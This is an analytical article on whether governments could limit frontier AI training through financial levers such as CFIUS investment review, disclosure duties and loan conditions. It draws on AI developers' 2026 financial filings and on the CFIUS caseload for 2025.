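# Investment screening and other financial controls on frontier AI training

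## How money limits the size of a training run, and where governments can act on it

Financial controls on AI training are rules that let a government influence the training of the largest AI models through the money that pays for it. Several such rules already exist for other purposes. In the United States, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign investments in American businesses for national security risk. The US Treasury bans, or requires notice of, certain American investments in technology firms tied to countries of concern. Securities law requires companies that sell shares to the public to disclose their finances. Government lenders and state-owned funds attach conditions to the money they provide.

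The case for using financial controls on AI starts from cost. Frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the largest scale of the day, spend sums that few organisations can raise. The usual measure of scale is training compute, the total arithmetic done to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). If money determines how much compute a developer can use, a government with some control over the money also has some control over the scale of training. The argument depends mostly on whether that condition holds.

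### What a training run pays for

A developer trains a model on thousands of specialised chips that work in parallel for weeks or months. It can buy the chips and house them in a data centre, or rent them by the hour from a cloud company. Either way, they are usually the largest cost, followed by pay for research staff, much of it in shares. Electricity costs little by comparison, but a developer that cannot get enough of it cannot train the model, however much money it has.

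The final run that produces a released model is a small part of what a developer spends on computing. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), published by the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that final runs made up 9.6% of the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024. Its estimates for MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers that disclosed their finances to list in Hong Kong in January 2026, are 22.6% and 12.3%. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. These estimates cover only three companies and have wide error bars. Still, they suggest that cutting a developer's budget may not shrink its final training run, because a developer that loses a fifth of its money can keep the run at full size by dropping some experiments, though it would then know less about what to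 train.

Denain and Wu also give a formula for turning compute into dollars:

cost = FLOP ÷ (chip's peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

If a chip has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, achieves 15% to 35% of that speed in the main phase of training (its utilisation), and rents for $1.50 to $3.00 an hour, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs between about $120 million and $560 million. At 25% utilisation and $2 an hour, it costs about $225 million. So a regulator who knows only the exact total a developer paid can estimate the size of the run only to within a factor of nearly five.

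### Where the money comes from

Large technology firms long paid for most of their building from operating cash flow, the cash a business generates from its sales after running costs. The firms behind the AI boom are shifting from cash flow to debt because their investment has grown faster than the cash available for it, according to *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026), a bulletin of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS, an institution that serves central banks).

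Selling shares is the main alternative to borrowing. A company can sell them in a private placement, to selected investors and without the full disclosure that a public offering requires, or list on a stock exchange. In January 2026 Aldasoro and colleagues thought share sales were a poor fit for data centres because valuations were volatile, investors were willing to buy only for short periods, and new shares dilute the existing owners. The largest companies have since turned to the stock market anyway. Anthropic filed in October 2026 for a listing that could raise up to $100 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026). Meta was seeking up to $95 billion at the time, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026).

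Debt takes more forms. A bond is a loan divided into tradable pieces. A convertible note is a loan that the investor may swap for shares, so a rule written for shareholders has to specify when the lender counts as one. Private credit is lending by investment funds and other non-bank lenders, which negotiate directly with the borrower and usually hold the loan until it falls due. Aldasoro and colleagues count more than $200 billion in outstanding private credit to AI-related firms, up from almost nothing about a decade earlier, though their category includes cloud and data companies well outside the frontier.

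Much of the borrowing never appears on the balance sheet of the company that benefits. BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026) describes the usual arrangement among hyperscalers, the few firms, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet, that run the largest data centres. Sponsors put share capital into a separate company, which borrows through private placements and builds or buys the data centre. The hyperscaler takes a minority stake, signs a long lease and often adds a guarantee. Its rent covers the debt payments, and private credit funds and other institutional investors hold the loans. A frontier developer may then rent computing from the hyperscaler, which leaves two companies between it and the lender. A rule that covers only payments into frontier developers would miss all of this financing.

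Supplier finance is even more complicated. Amazon and Google both own stakes in Anthropic and sell it computing power, Hindustan Times reports from the filing, so part of what they invest can return to them as revenue. In April 2026 the IMF noted that some firms in the AI supply chain increasingly rely on such circular financing. A supplier can also accept shares instead of cash for access to its chips, and a government that monitors payments would then see very little.

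State capital covers grants, public loans, guarantees and shareholdings, including those of sovereign funds, which are investment funds that states own.

### When money is the limit

An input is a binding constraint when its shortage sets the size of the run, so that more of any other input would not enlarge it. For a single run the relation is

C = min(M/p, H, E)

where C is training compute, M is the money the developer can put into the run, p is the price of a unit of compute, H is the compute that the chips it can obtain would deliver in the time available, and E is the compute that its power supply would support. The smallest of the three terms decides.

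Suppose that M/p is 10, H is 6 and E is 8, in any unit of compute. The developer can pay for 10 but has chips for only 6, so it trains at 6. Cutting its money by up to 40% doesn't change the size of the run, because M/p is still at least 6. Cutting its money by half lowers M/p to 5, which is now the smallest term, and the run shrinks by a sixth.

This kind of slack exists in practice. Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentator's reading of the company's listing documents.

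The formula describes a single moment, but its terms affect one another over time. Money buys chips and power, but slowly. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated on 5 November 2026, estimates that gigawatt-scale data centres take about two years to build. H and E are therefore close to fixed for a run planned for next spring, and much less so for one planned for 2029. A financial control that has no effect on the next run may still shrink a run three years away by stopping the developer from ordering the data centre now.

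If sellers of computing raised their prices until demand matched supply, p would rise, M/p would fall towards H, and the slack in the example would disappear. Slack lasts where suppliers charge less than buyers would pay and ration their chips through queues and long contracts. If a government restricts one company's funding while chips are scarce, the chips that company gives up go to a competitor, and the largest run in the world may be as large as before.

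### What a cut costs in time

When a cut does bind, its effect is easier to judge as a delay. Let training compute on trend grow g-fold each year, and let a lasting cut push it down by a factor k, after which it grows at the old rate from the lower level. The developer reaches any given scale later by d years, where gᵈ = k, and so

d = ln(k) / ln(g)

According to Epoch AI's dashboard, training compute for frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020. At that rate, halving a developer's compute (k = 2) delays it by ln 2 / ln 5 = 0.43 years, or about five months, and cutting compute to a tenth delays it by about seventeen months. In the worked case above, where halving the money reduced the size of the run by only a sixth, the delay is about six weeks.

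The formula assumes that the cut lasts, that growth resumes at the same rate, that no other money fills the gap and that the price of compute stays the same. It also measures delay in compute, not in what models can do. Better algorithms let a developer get more from the same amount of compute, and a developer short of compute has a strong incentive to look for them, so in this respect the formula overstates the delay in capability.

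A control that stops training budgets from growing is stronger than one that cuts them once. Epoch AI estimates that training costs grow 3.5× a year and chip performance per dollar grows 1.49× a year. Multiplied together, these give 5.2×, close to the 5× annual growth in compute, although Epoch AI measures them over different periods and the close match may be partly luck. Taken at face value, the estimates imply that a developer with a frozen training budget could increase its compute by only 49% a year, and would fall about nine months further behind the trend with each year of the freeze. A one-off halving of the budget would set it back five months in total.

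The growth rate, g, may fall. Epoch AI notes in a separate piece that OpenAI and Anthropic have expanded their computing power faster than the world total by taking a rising share of it, and that within a few years their growth may depend more on total chip production. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5× a year. If g fell to 2.5, halving compute would cause a delay of nine months instead of five. But chips would then probably be the binding constraint, so a financial control would cause no delay until it cut funding below what developers could spend on the available chips.

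### Four kinds of lever, and what each is good for

A financial lever is a rule that changes who may supply money to a developer, what the money may pay for, what the developer must disclose, or the terms on which it borrows or sells shares.

| The lever acts on | An existing tool | What it could most plausibly do |
|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the money | CFIUS review of a foreign investor | Limit or steer |
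| What the money buys | US Treasury rules on investment abroad | Limit |
| What the developer discloses | The prospectus of a company that sells shares to the public | See |
| The terms of the money | Conditions on a public loan or a state shareholding | Steer |

In practice, one tool can fit more than one row. CFIUS, for example, can block a deal or allow it under a mitigation agreement, which sets binding terms.

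A financial control can limit a training run, steer it or let the government see it, and it can do one of these well while failing at another. Limiting a run means making it smaller or later. Steering means changing how the developer goes about it. For example, a lender might require outside safety tests before each instalment of a loan, and the run could still be as large as ever. Seeing means that the government learns what is under way. When MiniMax and Z.ai listed in Hong Kong, the duty to disclose did not itself cap what either company could train, but the documents gave outsiders the spending figures on which Denain and Wu built their estimates.

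The three also require different amounts of leverage. To limit training, a government has to make money the binding constraint and keep it there. Steering takes less, because even a developer that isn't short of money will accept conditions if they cost it less than switching to the next-best source of funds. A public loan two percentage points cheaper than private credit can secure a fair amount of safety testing, but if the conditions become too costly, the developer will borrow elsewhere. Seeing takes even less, because the developer only has to want something that brings a duty to disclose, such as a stock-market listing.

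### Money or chips

Writers on AI governance have mostly focused on hardware. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (February 2024) makes the fullest case for this approach. It argues that four properties make compute governable: large clusters are detectable, owners can exclude others from using their chips, anyone can count chips and rate their speed, and very few firms control the supply. One company, TSMC, makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. The paper also scores data, algorithms and talent on these properties and ranks compute highest, but it does not score money.

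Money would meet some parts of that test better than others. It is easy to count, but the amount a developer raises is a poor guide to how many FLOP it will buy. Outsiders can see a public share sale but may never hear of a private placement. Money is weakest on exclusion. Two companies cannot use the same chip at the same moment, but a developer can replace an investment that a government blocks with money from another investor. No firm dominates finance as TSMC dominates advanced chipmaking. However, a developer raises funds a year or more before the data centre they pay for is running, so a government that acted at that stage would have longer to think than one that waited to control the chips.

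The proposal to use money as a point of control is more recent, and it relies more on private investors and companies than on governments. In *Who Can Say No?* (October 2026), Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues ask investment funds, insurers, cloud providers and customers to provide money, insurance and computing only to developers under independent supervision. They want legislatures to attach the same condition to budgets for buying frontier systems for government use. Three of them work on tools for the kind of decision review they recommend. They explicitly ask nobody to slow down, so their plan is for monitoring and steering development. They also concede that these conditions will bind only willing developers and that the rest will need a law.

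They themselves write that the capital already committed "bets on speed", which raises a further difficulty. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) raises a similar concern, that heavy debt and high valuations push companies to automate faster to justify existing investment. Investors who could demand caution stand to gain from haste, so a government using financial controls would be working against the interests of the people whose money it wants to use.

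### Five conditions

For a financial lever to limit the scale of training, five things have to hold together.

1. Money binds. In the terms of the formula, M/p is the smallest of the three, or the lever is strong enough to make it so.
2. The lever reaches that money. A rule on foreign shareholders does nothing about a developer that pays for its run out of revenue or through a lease.
3. The trigger tracks training scale. Suppose a rule applies to any developer that spends $1 billion on research computing. If final runs take between a tenth and a quarter of such budgets, and costs vary as Denain and Wu assume, the largest run behind that figure could be anything from about 2 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The rule would catch companies that train small models and run many experiments, and miss some that do the reverse.
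4. Other money does not replace what the lever withholds, at least not quickly or at a similar price.
5. Governments adopt the lever and keep it, even when a rival country does not or when the economy has come to depend on the spending.

Financial controls can limit the size of a training run only if all five conditions hold. Controls meant to steer developers can work even when money isn't what limits the run, and they can tolerate some replacement funding if it costs more than complying. Controls meant to show governments what developers are doing need only a rule that reaches the developer, a trigger close enough to training, and a government willing to keep the rule in place.

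## Whether frontier developers are short of money

A bank balance alone can't show whether a developer is short of money, because the developer may already have promised the money to suppliers. Funding also differs between developers. Anthropic and OpenAI grew on outside capital, Google and Meta pay for AI out of their other businesses, and Chinese start-ups work with far smaller sums.

Anthropic is the best-documented case. The evidence comes from its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October 2026, and from an amendment of 2 November that added third-quarter results.

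### Anthropic's cash

By 30 September 2026, Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion since its founding and still held $95.6 billion in cash and $36.3 billion in short-term investments, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026). It had therefore spent only about $9 billion of investors' money. Its $6.2 billion of debt was all in convertible notes issued to Amazon. At the end of June, only two non-bank companies, Google and Berkshire Hathaway, held more cash, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026).

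Most of Anthropic's $104 billion net loss for the first nine months of 2026 used no cash. Convertible notes and similar instruments accounted for $94.3 billion of it. As Anthropic's valuation rose, so did the value of the shares it would owe the holders, and accounting rules count that increase as a loss. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* (2026) misreads the loss for the first half of the year by attributing it largely to the cost of computing. The operating loss for the nine months was $1.3 billion, on revenue of $33.2 billion.

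In November Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq exchange in the largest initial public offering (a company's first sale of shares to the public) ever made. Press reports gave several totals for it. *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut* (Mascarenhas and Lipschultz) reports $81.3 billion, which was the basic sale of 980 million shares at $83 each. The underwriters, the banks that run such a sale, then used their option to buy another 147 million shares, which brought the offering to $93.5 billion. A separate private placement of $26.0 billion brought the total to $119.5 billion, as Anthropic (2026) announced when the sale closed. Anthropic received $117.6 billion of this before fees, and the rest went to its co-founders, who sold some of their own shares.

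Investors ordered nearly seven times the shares on offer, but that overstates demand because investors who expect to get only part of their order tend to ask for more. The price is better evidence of demand. Anthropic had marketed the shares at $70 to $78 and sold them at $83, in a week when the Nasdaq 100 index fell 4.4%. They closed their first day at $97.17, according to Ekonomist's *Dev halka arzın ardından gözler yapay zeka şirketinin hisselerinde* (2026). At that price the company would have raised about $16 billion more from the public, so it had not raised as much as investors were willing to provide.

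The buyers in the private placement all make or sell chips, memory or cloud computing. They were AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, an arm of TSMC, and Nvidia, which alone took $10 billion. Suppliers had also joined Anthropic's funding round in May, when Micron, Samsung and SK hynix invested, and $15 billion of that round was money that hyperscalers had already committed, according to GIC (2026), Singapore's sovereign fund. These companies profit when Anthropic buys more computing, so they have a reason to keep funding it after other investors lose interest.

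### What Anthropic has promised to pay

This money has to be weighed against Anthropic's computing contracts. Press figures for their total range from $417 billion to $895.4 billion, mainly because they count different things. Anthropic left the overall total blank in its October prospectus, so journalists added up the contracts themselves. *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* (UA.News, 2026) reports Fortune's count. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (International Business Times UK, 2026) explains how figures from Reuters and MarketWatch differ. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) gives its own sum. Anthropic disclosed the official total only in its November amendment, and *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes it.

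| Figure | Where it comes from | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $417 billion | Fortune, relayed by UA.News | Signed agreements with computing suppliers, lasting from one to 20 years |
| At least $518 billion | Reuters, relayed by International Business Times UK | Spending expected over a decade, from an earlier confidential draft |
| $542–567 billion | Fortune, relayed by UA.News | The $417 billion plus $125–150 billion of capacity reserved for 2028–2031 |
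| About $800 billion | Tom's Hardware | Its own sum of contracts for Google's and Nvidia's AI chips |
| Up to $807 billion | MarketWatch, relayed by International Business Times UK | Firm commitments and possible spending together |
| $895.4 billion | Amended filing, quoted by Rijo | Purchase commitments and leases signed up to 30 September and in the weeks after |

UA.News dates the $417 billion to the end of 2025. That is probably a mistake, since Anthropic's purchase commitments were then only $55 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026). Anthropic could spend more than the official total, which leaves out the $125–150 billion it plans to spend on Google's chips and more than $20 billion on AMD's, because those deals carry no fixed dollar commitment.

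The payment dates matter more than the total. About $69.8 billion falls due within twelve months of September 2026 and $447.5 billion before the end of 2030. The other half falls due between then and 2045.

### Whether Anthropic can pay

A rough stress test assumes that Anthropic's revenue stays at its third-quarter level for the 17 quarters to the end of 2030, that its costs other than computing stay the same, and that it buys no computing beyond what it has already agreed to buy.

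| October 2026 to December 2030 | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Cash and short-term investments at the start | 131.9 |
| November share sale and private placement, before fees | 117.6 |
| Revenue at the third-quarter rate | 288.3 |
| Costs other than computing, without a one-off non-cash charge | −95.6 |
| Available for computing | 442.2 |
| Computing commitments due by the end of 2030 | 447.5 |

Anthropic would end up about $5 billion short after more than four years without growth, a gap well within the estimate's margin of error. The test overstates shortfalls by ignoring interest on the cash and counting staff pay in shares as cash, but it also understates them by leaving out the Google and AMD chips that have no fixed price yet.

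Revenue could also fall. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's commitments are fixed while its customers can leave at any time. If revenue settled 25% below its third-quarter level, the gap would be roughly $65 billion, even after savings on marketing and on fees to sales partners. Hindustan Times reports that Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Research Partners, expects the company to make a profit for another quarter or two and then return to losses.

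The same arithmetic can be used to estimate what a government would achieve by blocking a share sale. Without the November money, and with payments spread evenly after the first year, Anthropic would run out of cash in about the spring of 2029 instead of near the end of 2030. It could still pay for the computing it has ordered for the coming year. Revenue grew 47% in the third quarter alone, and if it averaged a little over 1.5 times its third-quarter level over the period, the extra would replace the whole $117.6 billion.

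A shortage of money would also take time to reduce the amount of computing a developer gets. Reuters found that about 80% of the spending in the earlier draft was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. A developer with such contracts keeps receiving the computing until it defaults or renegotiates, and first cuts staff, marketing and other flexible spending. A financial control imposed after the developer has signed therefore has little effect until the contracts run out.

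### What is scarce instead

Anthropic's explanation is that it lacks computing power. The company wrote in the filing that it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute", according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). Anthropic is selling shares, so it has an obvious reason to describe its main problem as excess demand.

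Anthropic's spending fits the claim, though. In the third quarter it paid $5.0 billion for computing on short-term contracts, at prices significantly higher than those of its multi-year deals. That was about half of its $9.9 billion bill for computing and infrastructure, and it expects its use of short-term computing to grow. A developer short of money wouldn't rent so much computing at a premium. But the premium raises p, which brings what Anthropic's money can buy (M/p) closer to what its chips can deliver (H).

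A developer that can't meet customer demand may still have enough computing for training. Anthropic runs all its computing as one pool, and Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.9 billion of the $8.9 billion Anthropic spent on computing in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and the company's own use of its models. Anthropic could have served more customers by training less, but chose not to. If its supply of computing shrank, it could protect a large training run by turning away more customers, though it would lose some revenue.

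Other evidence for a physical limit comes mostly from the spring of 2026. Fortune (2026) described rising chip costs and constrained data-centre expansion across the industry. The head of a cloud company told the Wall Street Journal that the power available through 2026 was "already all spoken for" (Tech Brew, 2026). An expert interviewed in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* said that AI companies preferred limiting each customer's use to raising prices, a form of rationing that leaves buyers with spare money.

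Alderson argues on his personal blog that many people misread delayed data centres as a sign that financing has dried up. He blames the delays on power, memory chips and a shortage of construction workers, and notes that the price of one common type of computer memory rose from $110 to $415 between May and December 2025. This is one writer's interpretation, and higher memory prices could also leave a builder on a fixed budget short of money.

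Epoch AI's analysis of whether financing will hold back AI computing describes a loan arrangement that gives firmer support. Investors led by funds managed by the investment firm Apollo committed $34.5 billion of debt to buy racks of TPUs, Google's own AI chips, for Anthropic's use. Broadcom, which supplies the racks, backs the debt up to a fixed maximum. The lenders pay in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, as the equipment arrives, and expect to have paid out around $24 billion by the summer of 2027. They committed the full sum before most of the machines existed, so the speed of manufacturing determines how fast they pay out the money.

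### OpenAI

OpenAI's finances are harder to judge because it has filed only confidentially for a stock market listing. The journalist Ed Zitron made its audited accounts for 2025 public, and the Financial Times verified them, according to Cape Fear Advisors in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. They show revenue of $13.07 billion, costs of about $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion. Close to half of the costs were payments to Microsoft.

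OpenAI therefore spent about $2.60 for every dollar it earned, compared with $1.04 for Anthropic in a later period, the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic had spent about $3 for each dollar of revenue in the first nine months of 2025, so OpenAI's ratio may also have changed a good deal since.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI announced a $122 billion funding round in March 2026, at a valuation of $852 billion. The money raised was nearly six times OpenAI's operating loss for 2025. It would last much less than six years if OpenAI's computing bills grew the way Anthropic's have, but it left OpenAI in no immediate danger of running short.

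Mascarenhas and Lipschultz report that OpenAI doesn't plan to go public before 2027. According to Business Today, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had delayed the listing to address safety concerns. A company about to run out of cash would struggle to delay a listing, whatever its reasons. But the delay also spared OpenAI from selling shares in a falling market, so it is only weak evidence that the company has enough cash. For now, OpenAI depends on private investors more than Anthropic does, so a rule on private placements would affect it more.

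### Google, Meta and SpaceX

In a company with other large businesses, management decides how much money is available for training. Alphabet, Google's parent, could spend more on AI by spending less on something else or by paying its shareholders less. Its outside fundraising is therefore weaker evidence that it needs money than a start-up's is.

Even so, the amounts have become very large. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reports that Google announced plans in June 2026 to raise $80 billion for its AI build-out. The Miami Herald reported that the plan included $30 billion in public offerings, half of it tied to preferred stock that must later convert into ordinary shares, and a $40 billion programme for selling new shares gradually at the market price. Berkshire Hathaway also bought shares. Meta plans to raise up to $95 billion.

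These plans continue the move away from cash flow that economists at the BIS had described in January. Income Magazine, a Romanian outlet relaying CNBC, reports in *Anthropic raportează venituri trimestriale de 17 miliarde de dolari* (2026) that heavy investment is putting pressure on the largest technology companies' cash flow. But at the end of June, the month in which it announced its share sales, Alphabet held more than Anthropic's $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. It chose to keep its reserves and finance growth from outside. If a government stopped it from selling shares, it would have to spend those reserves instead, and it could do so for years before having to cut its AI budget.

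SpaceX is an example of a company that has both money and chips but does not use all of them for its own models. It merged with xAI, Elon Musk's AI developer, in February 2026 and raised $75 billion in its stock market listing in June. Between May and October, it agreed to rent computing power on its Nvidia chips to Anthropic for up to $120.5 billion through 2029. SpaceX presumably expected a better return from renting those chips to a rival than from training more on them itself. If so, neither money nor chips limited the size of xAI's training runs.

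### Chinese developers

The smaller Chinese developers are the most likely to be short of money. The Information reported in August that DeepSeek's revenue had reached $70 million as of July 2026, ten times its 2025 level. Anthropic took in that much every nine or ten hours in the third quarter. By Denain and Wu's formula, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $225 million at mid-range prices, more than three times DeepSeek's revenue. A company in that position needs an owner or investors to pay for training. DeepSeek was in funding talks and might list its shares, as MiniMax and Z.ai have done.

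That doesn't prove that money is the binding constraint for them, because US export controls also restrict the advanced chips that Chinese companies can buy. Alibaba and ByteDance can pay for AI out of their other businesses, as Google does, so money is less likely to be the constraint for them than for DeepSeek or MiniMax.

### Short of money or unsure of the return

A developer may train less than it could afford because it doubts that more training would be profitable. It has to order computing before it knows how many customers it will have. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) explains that ordering too much shrinks a developer's margins, while ordering too little sends customers to competitors. Anthropic usually books computing 12 to 18 months ahead, so it needed a lot of short-term computing when demand exceeded its forecast.

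A developer may place a small order for computing power because it is cautious or because it is short of money, and outsiders can't tell which from the order alone. A control that reduces a developer's funds will shrink its order if it is short of money, but will not affect a cautious developer unless it is left with less than it planned to spend. A control that makes financing more expensive affects every order, because each one must earn a higher return to be worth placing.

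For chips, however, the price of money has a modest effect. Suppose a developer spends K on chips and has to recover the cost over five years, the length of Anthropic's leases on TPUs. If the yearly cost of capital is c, the chips must earn each year, after running costs,

R = K × c ÷ (1 − (1 + c)⁻⁵)

With K at $10 billion and c at 8.5%, roughly the yield that Mowshowitz reports on Anthropic's junior debt, R is $2.54 billion. At 12% it is $2.77 billion. This rise of 3.5 percentage points would be severe in most credit markets, but it increases the income that the chips must earn by only 9%, because the chips will soon be out of date and most of R goes to repaying their price rather than to interest. A developer whose forecast of demand can be wrong by half will not change its plans much over 9%. The effect is larger for the data-centre building, which its owner pays off over a much longer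 period.

Expected revenue matters far more, to developers and investors alike. Before the prospectus became public, PitchBook (2026) calculated that Anthropic's earlier valuation of $965 billion required gross margins of 40% to 50% and 2030 revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion, five to nearly seven times the third-quarter pace. Investors in November accepted a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, which requires expectations at least as ambitious, and those expectations could fall much faster than any government could draft a rule.

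In the autumn of 2026 there were signs that frontier developers might find it harder to raise money. Technology shares fell, and Nvidia's dropped for five days running even though its earnings beat expectations. At the low point some on Wall Street suggested a valuation of $1.1 trillion for Anthropic, after talk of $2 trillion months earlier. Higher interest rates could also make it harder for data-centre builders to borrow, according to Income Magazine.

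The builders are the more exposed group because they borrow heavily and for long periods. They also supply the developers, so if a builder fails to get a loan in 2026, a developer may find in 2028 that it has cash but no data centre to rent. The developer would experience this as a shortage of power or chips, although it began as another company's shortage of money.

### What would make money bind

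Money would start to limit developers if chips and power became plentiful enough that a developer's budget ran out first, or if suppliers raised prices until buyers had no spare cash. The largest data centres take about two years to build, so neither chips nor power is likely to become plentiful quickly. Money would also become a limit if revenue stalled while payments for computing kept rising, which the contracts make possible well before 2030. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the capacity is delivered. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year.

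Chinese start-ups would run short of money first, if they haven't already. Anthropic and OpenAI would probably follow, in 2028 or later, if their sales stopped growing and investors lost patience at the same time. Government financial controls would limit their training most at that point, but the companies would already be cutting back. Google and Meta would run short last, because advertising income would still pay for a good deal of their training even if investors stopped buying their shares and bonds.

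## Review of foreign investment: CFIUS and its counterparts

Even if a frontier developer ran short of money, a government would need legal power over investors to control the developer's funding. The United States has had such a power over foreign investors since 1988, when Congress allowed the President to block their deals on national security grounds. President Ford set up CFIUS, the committee that reviews these deals, in 1975 to monitor foreign investment. The Treasury chairs it, and its other members include the departments of State, Defense, Justice, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security, along with two offices of the President's staff.

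CFIUS gets its authority from Section 721 of the Defense Production Act. The President may block a deal under that section only if there is credible evidence that the foreign investor might act in a way that threatens national security, and only if he judges other laws inadequate to address the threat. Because the threat must come from the foreign investor, an American fund can pay for a training run of any size without CFIUS review, and so can a foreign fund that stays passive.

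### Which investments the committee can review

CFIUS has always been able to review deals that give a foreigner control of a US business. Control means the power to decide important matters, whether or not the investor uses it, so a large minority shareholder may have control. This authority does not cover a holding of 10% or less of the voting shares if the investor holds it purely as a passive investment.

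A reform in 2018, the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act, added some investments that fall short of control. The US business has to work with critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data, and the investor has to gain at least one of these rights:

- access to important technical information that is not public
- a seat or an observer's place on the board, or the right to nominate someone to one
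- a part in decisions about the technology, infrastructure or data, other than by voting its shares

A foreign investor who gives up all three can invest a great deal of money. Anthropic's funding round in May 2026 valued the company at $965 billion, so a 5% stake was worth about $48 billion. That would pay for more than 200 training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP at $225 million each.

Several other kinds of foreign funding also fall outside CFIUS review. A foreign bank's loan is not normally covered unless the bank gets rights like a shareholder's. When a foreign investor joins an American-run fund as a limited partner, with no say in management, the fund's investments usually count as American. A foreign company that builds a data centre from scratch has not bought a US business, although CFIUS can review the purchase of land near military bases, ports and similar sites.

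### When a company has to file

Most filings are voluntary, but the parties must file at least 30 days before the deal closes in two situations. The first is when an investor in which a foreign state holds 49% or more takes at least 25% of a business with critical technology, infrastructure or data. The second involves critical technology, which in practice means export-controlled technology. The parties must file if the investment gives the investor control or any of the three rights above, and the business would need a US licence to export its technology to that investor.

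The percentage test gets harder to meet as a developer grows. A state fund would have had to invest about $241 billion to own 25% of Anthropic in May, nearly four times what the whole funding round raised. A fund that pays $25 million for a quarter of a start-up worth $100 million meets the same test, even though the start-up could not afford a large training run.

The export-control test could follow training scale more closely, as it would have under a rule the Biden administration issued in January 2025. The rule added the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of the most advanced closed models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, to the export control list. Any developer of such a model would have been producing a critical technology, so foreign investors from most countries would have had to file with CFIUS if they wanted a board seat or technical information. The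 Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

### From filing to decision

The parties can send a short declaration, which the committee has 30 days to assess, or a full notice. A notice starts a review of up to 45 days. The committee can then open an investigation of up to 45 more days, which it can extend once by 15 days in extraordinary circumstances. If the case goes to the President, he has 15 days to decide it. A single notice can therefore take up to 120 days.

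During this time the committee can negotiate a mitigation agreement or impose conditions. If no terms would address the risk, it can refer the deal to the President, who may prohibit it or order the investor to sell. Parties who need more time withdraw and refile their notice, which restarts the clock. Government shutdowns stop the clock, and the funding lapses that affected cases filed in 2025 stopped it for more than 120 days in total.

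Parties that file voluntarily do so mainly to get safe harbour, which means the committee normally can't reopen a deal it has cleared unless the parties misled it or broke their agreement. This makes CFIUS a poor tool for a technology that changes quickly. If training compute keeps growing 5× a year, a developer whose foreign investor gets clearance today will be training with 125 times as much compute in three years, and the committee could not reopen the deal because of that growth alone.

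### The caseload in 2025

CFIUS reported 347 transactions for 2025, made up of 140 declarations and 207 notices. Some deals appear more than once because the parties filed again, and a legal analysis in the National Law Review puts the number of separate deals at about 274.

The committee cleared 92 of the declarations and asked for a full notice in 36 cases. It investigated 114 of the notices. Parties withdrew 61 notices and refiled 51. They abandoned the other ten deals, seven of them because the committee could find no adequate terms or the parties refused the terms it proposed. Presidential orders prohibited two deals. One order, in July 2025, unwound an acquisition that had closed in 2020, as the law firm A&O Shearman notes in an article on Mondaq.

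At the end of 2025 the committee was monitoring 234 mitigation agreements and conditions. Its member agencies made 40 site visits that year, about half as many as in 2024. The committee also looks for unreported deals. It identified thousands of possible ones in 2025, investigated 90 and requested a filing for nine.

These figures give little information about AI. CFIUS sorts companies by standard industry codes, which have no category for AI developers. It counted 166 filings that involved companies with critical technology, but that category also includes weapons makers and chip designers.

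Law firms give two figures for the share of the 207 notices that ended in mitigation, both from the committee's own report. The 7% in the National Law Review counts only deals that the committee cleared under an agreement. The 12% given by A&O Shearman and another law firm writing on Mondaq counts every notice on which the committee took protective measures, including deals that never went ahead.

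| Measure taken on notices filed in 2025 | Notices |
|---|---|
| Deal cleared under a mitigation agreement | 15 |
| Deal abandoned, with an agreement to deal with remaining risks | 2 |
| Deal abandoned, with conditions in the letter allowing withdrawal | 5 |
| Temporary measures while the committee reviewed the deal | 2 |
| Presidential order to prohibit and divest | 2 |
| Total given by CFIUS | 25 |

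The rows add up to 26, so one notice probably appears in two of them. Morgan Lewis' *More Filings, Not More Certainty* (2026) gives both figures. For a developer that wants to take foreign money, 7% is the better estimate of the chance of closing a deal with conditions attached, and 12% of the chance of any kind of trouble.

### Whether mitigation could cap training

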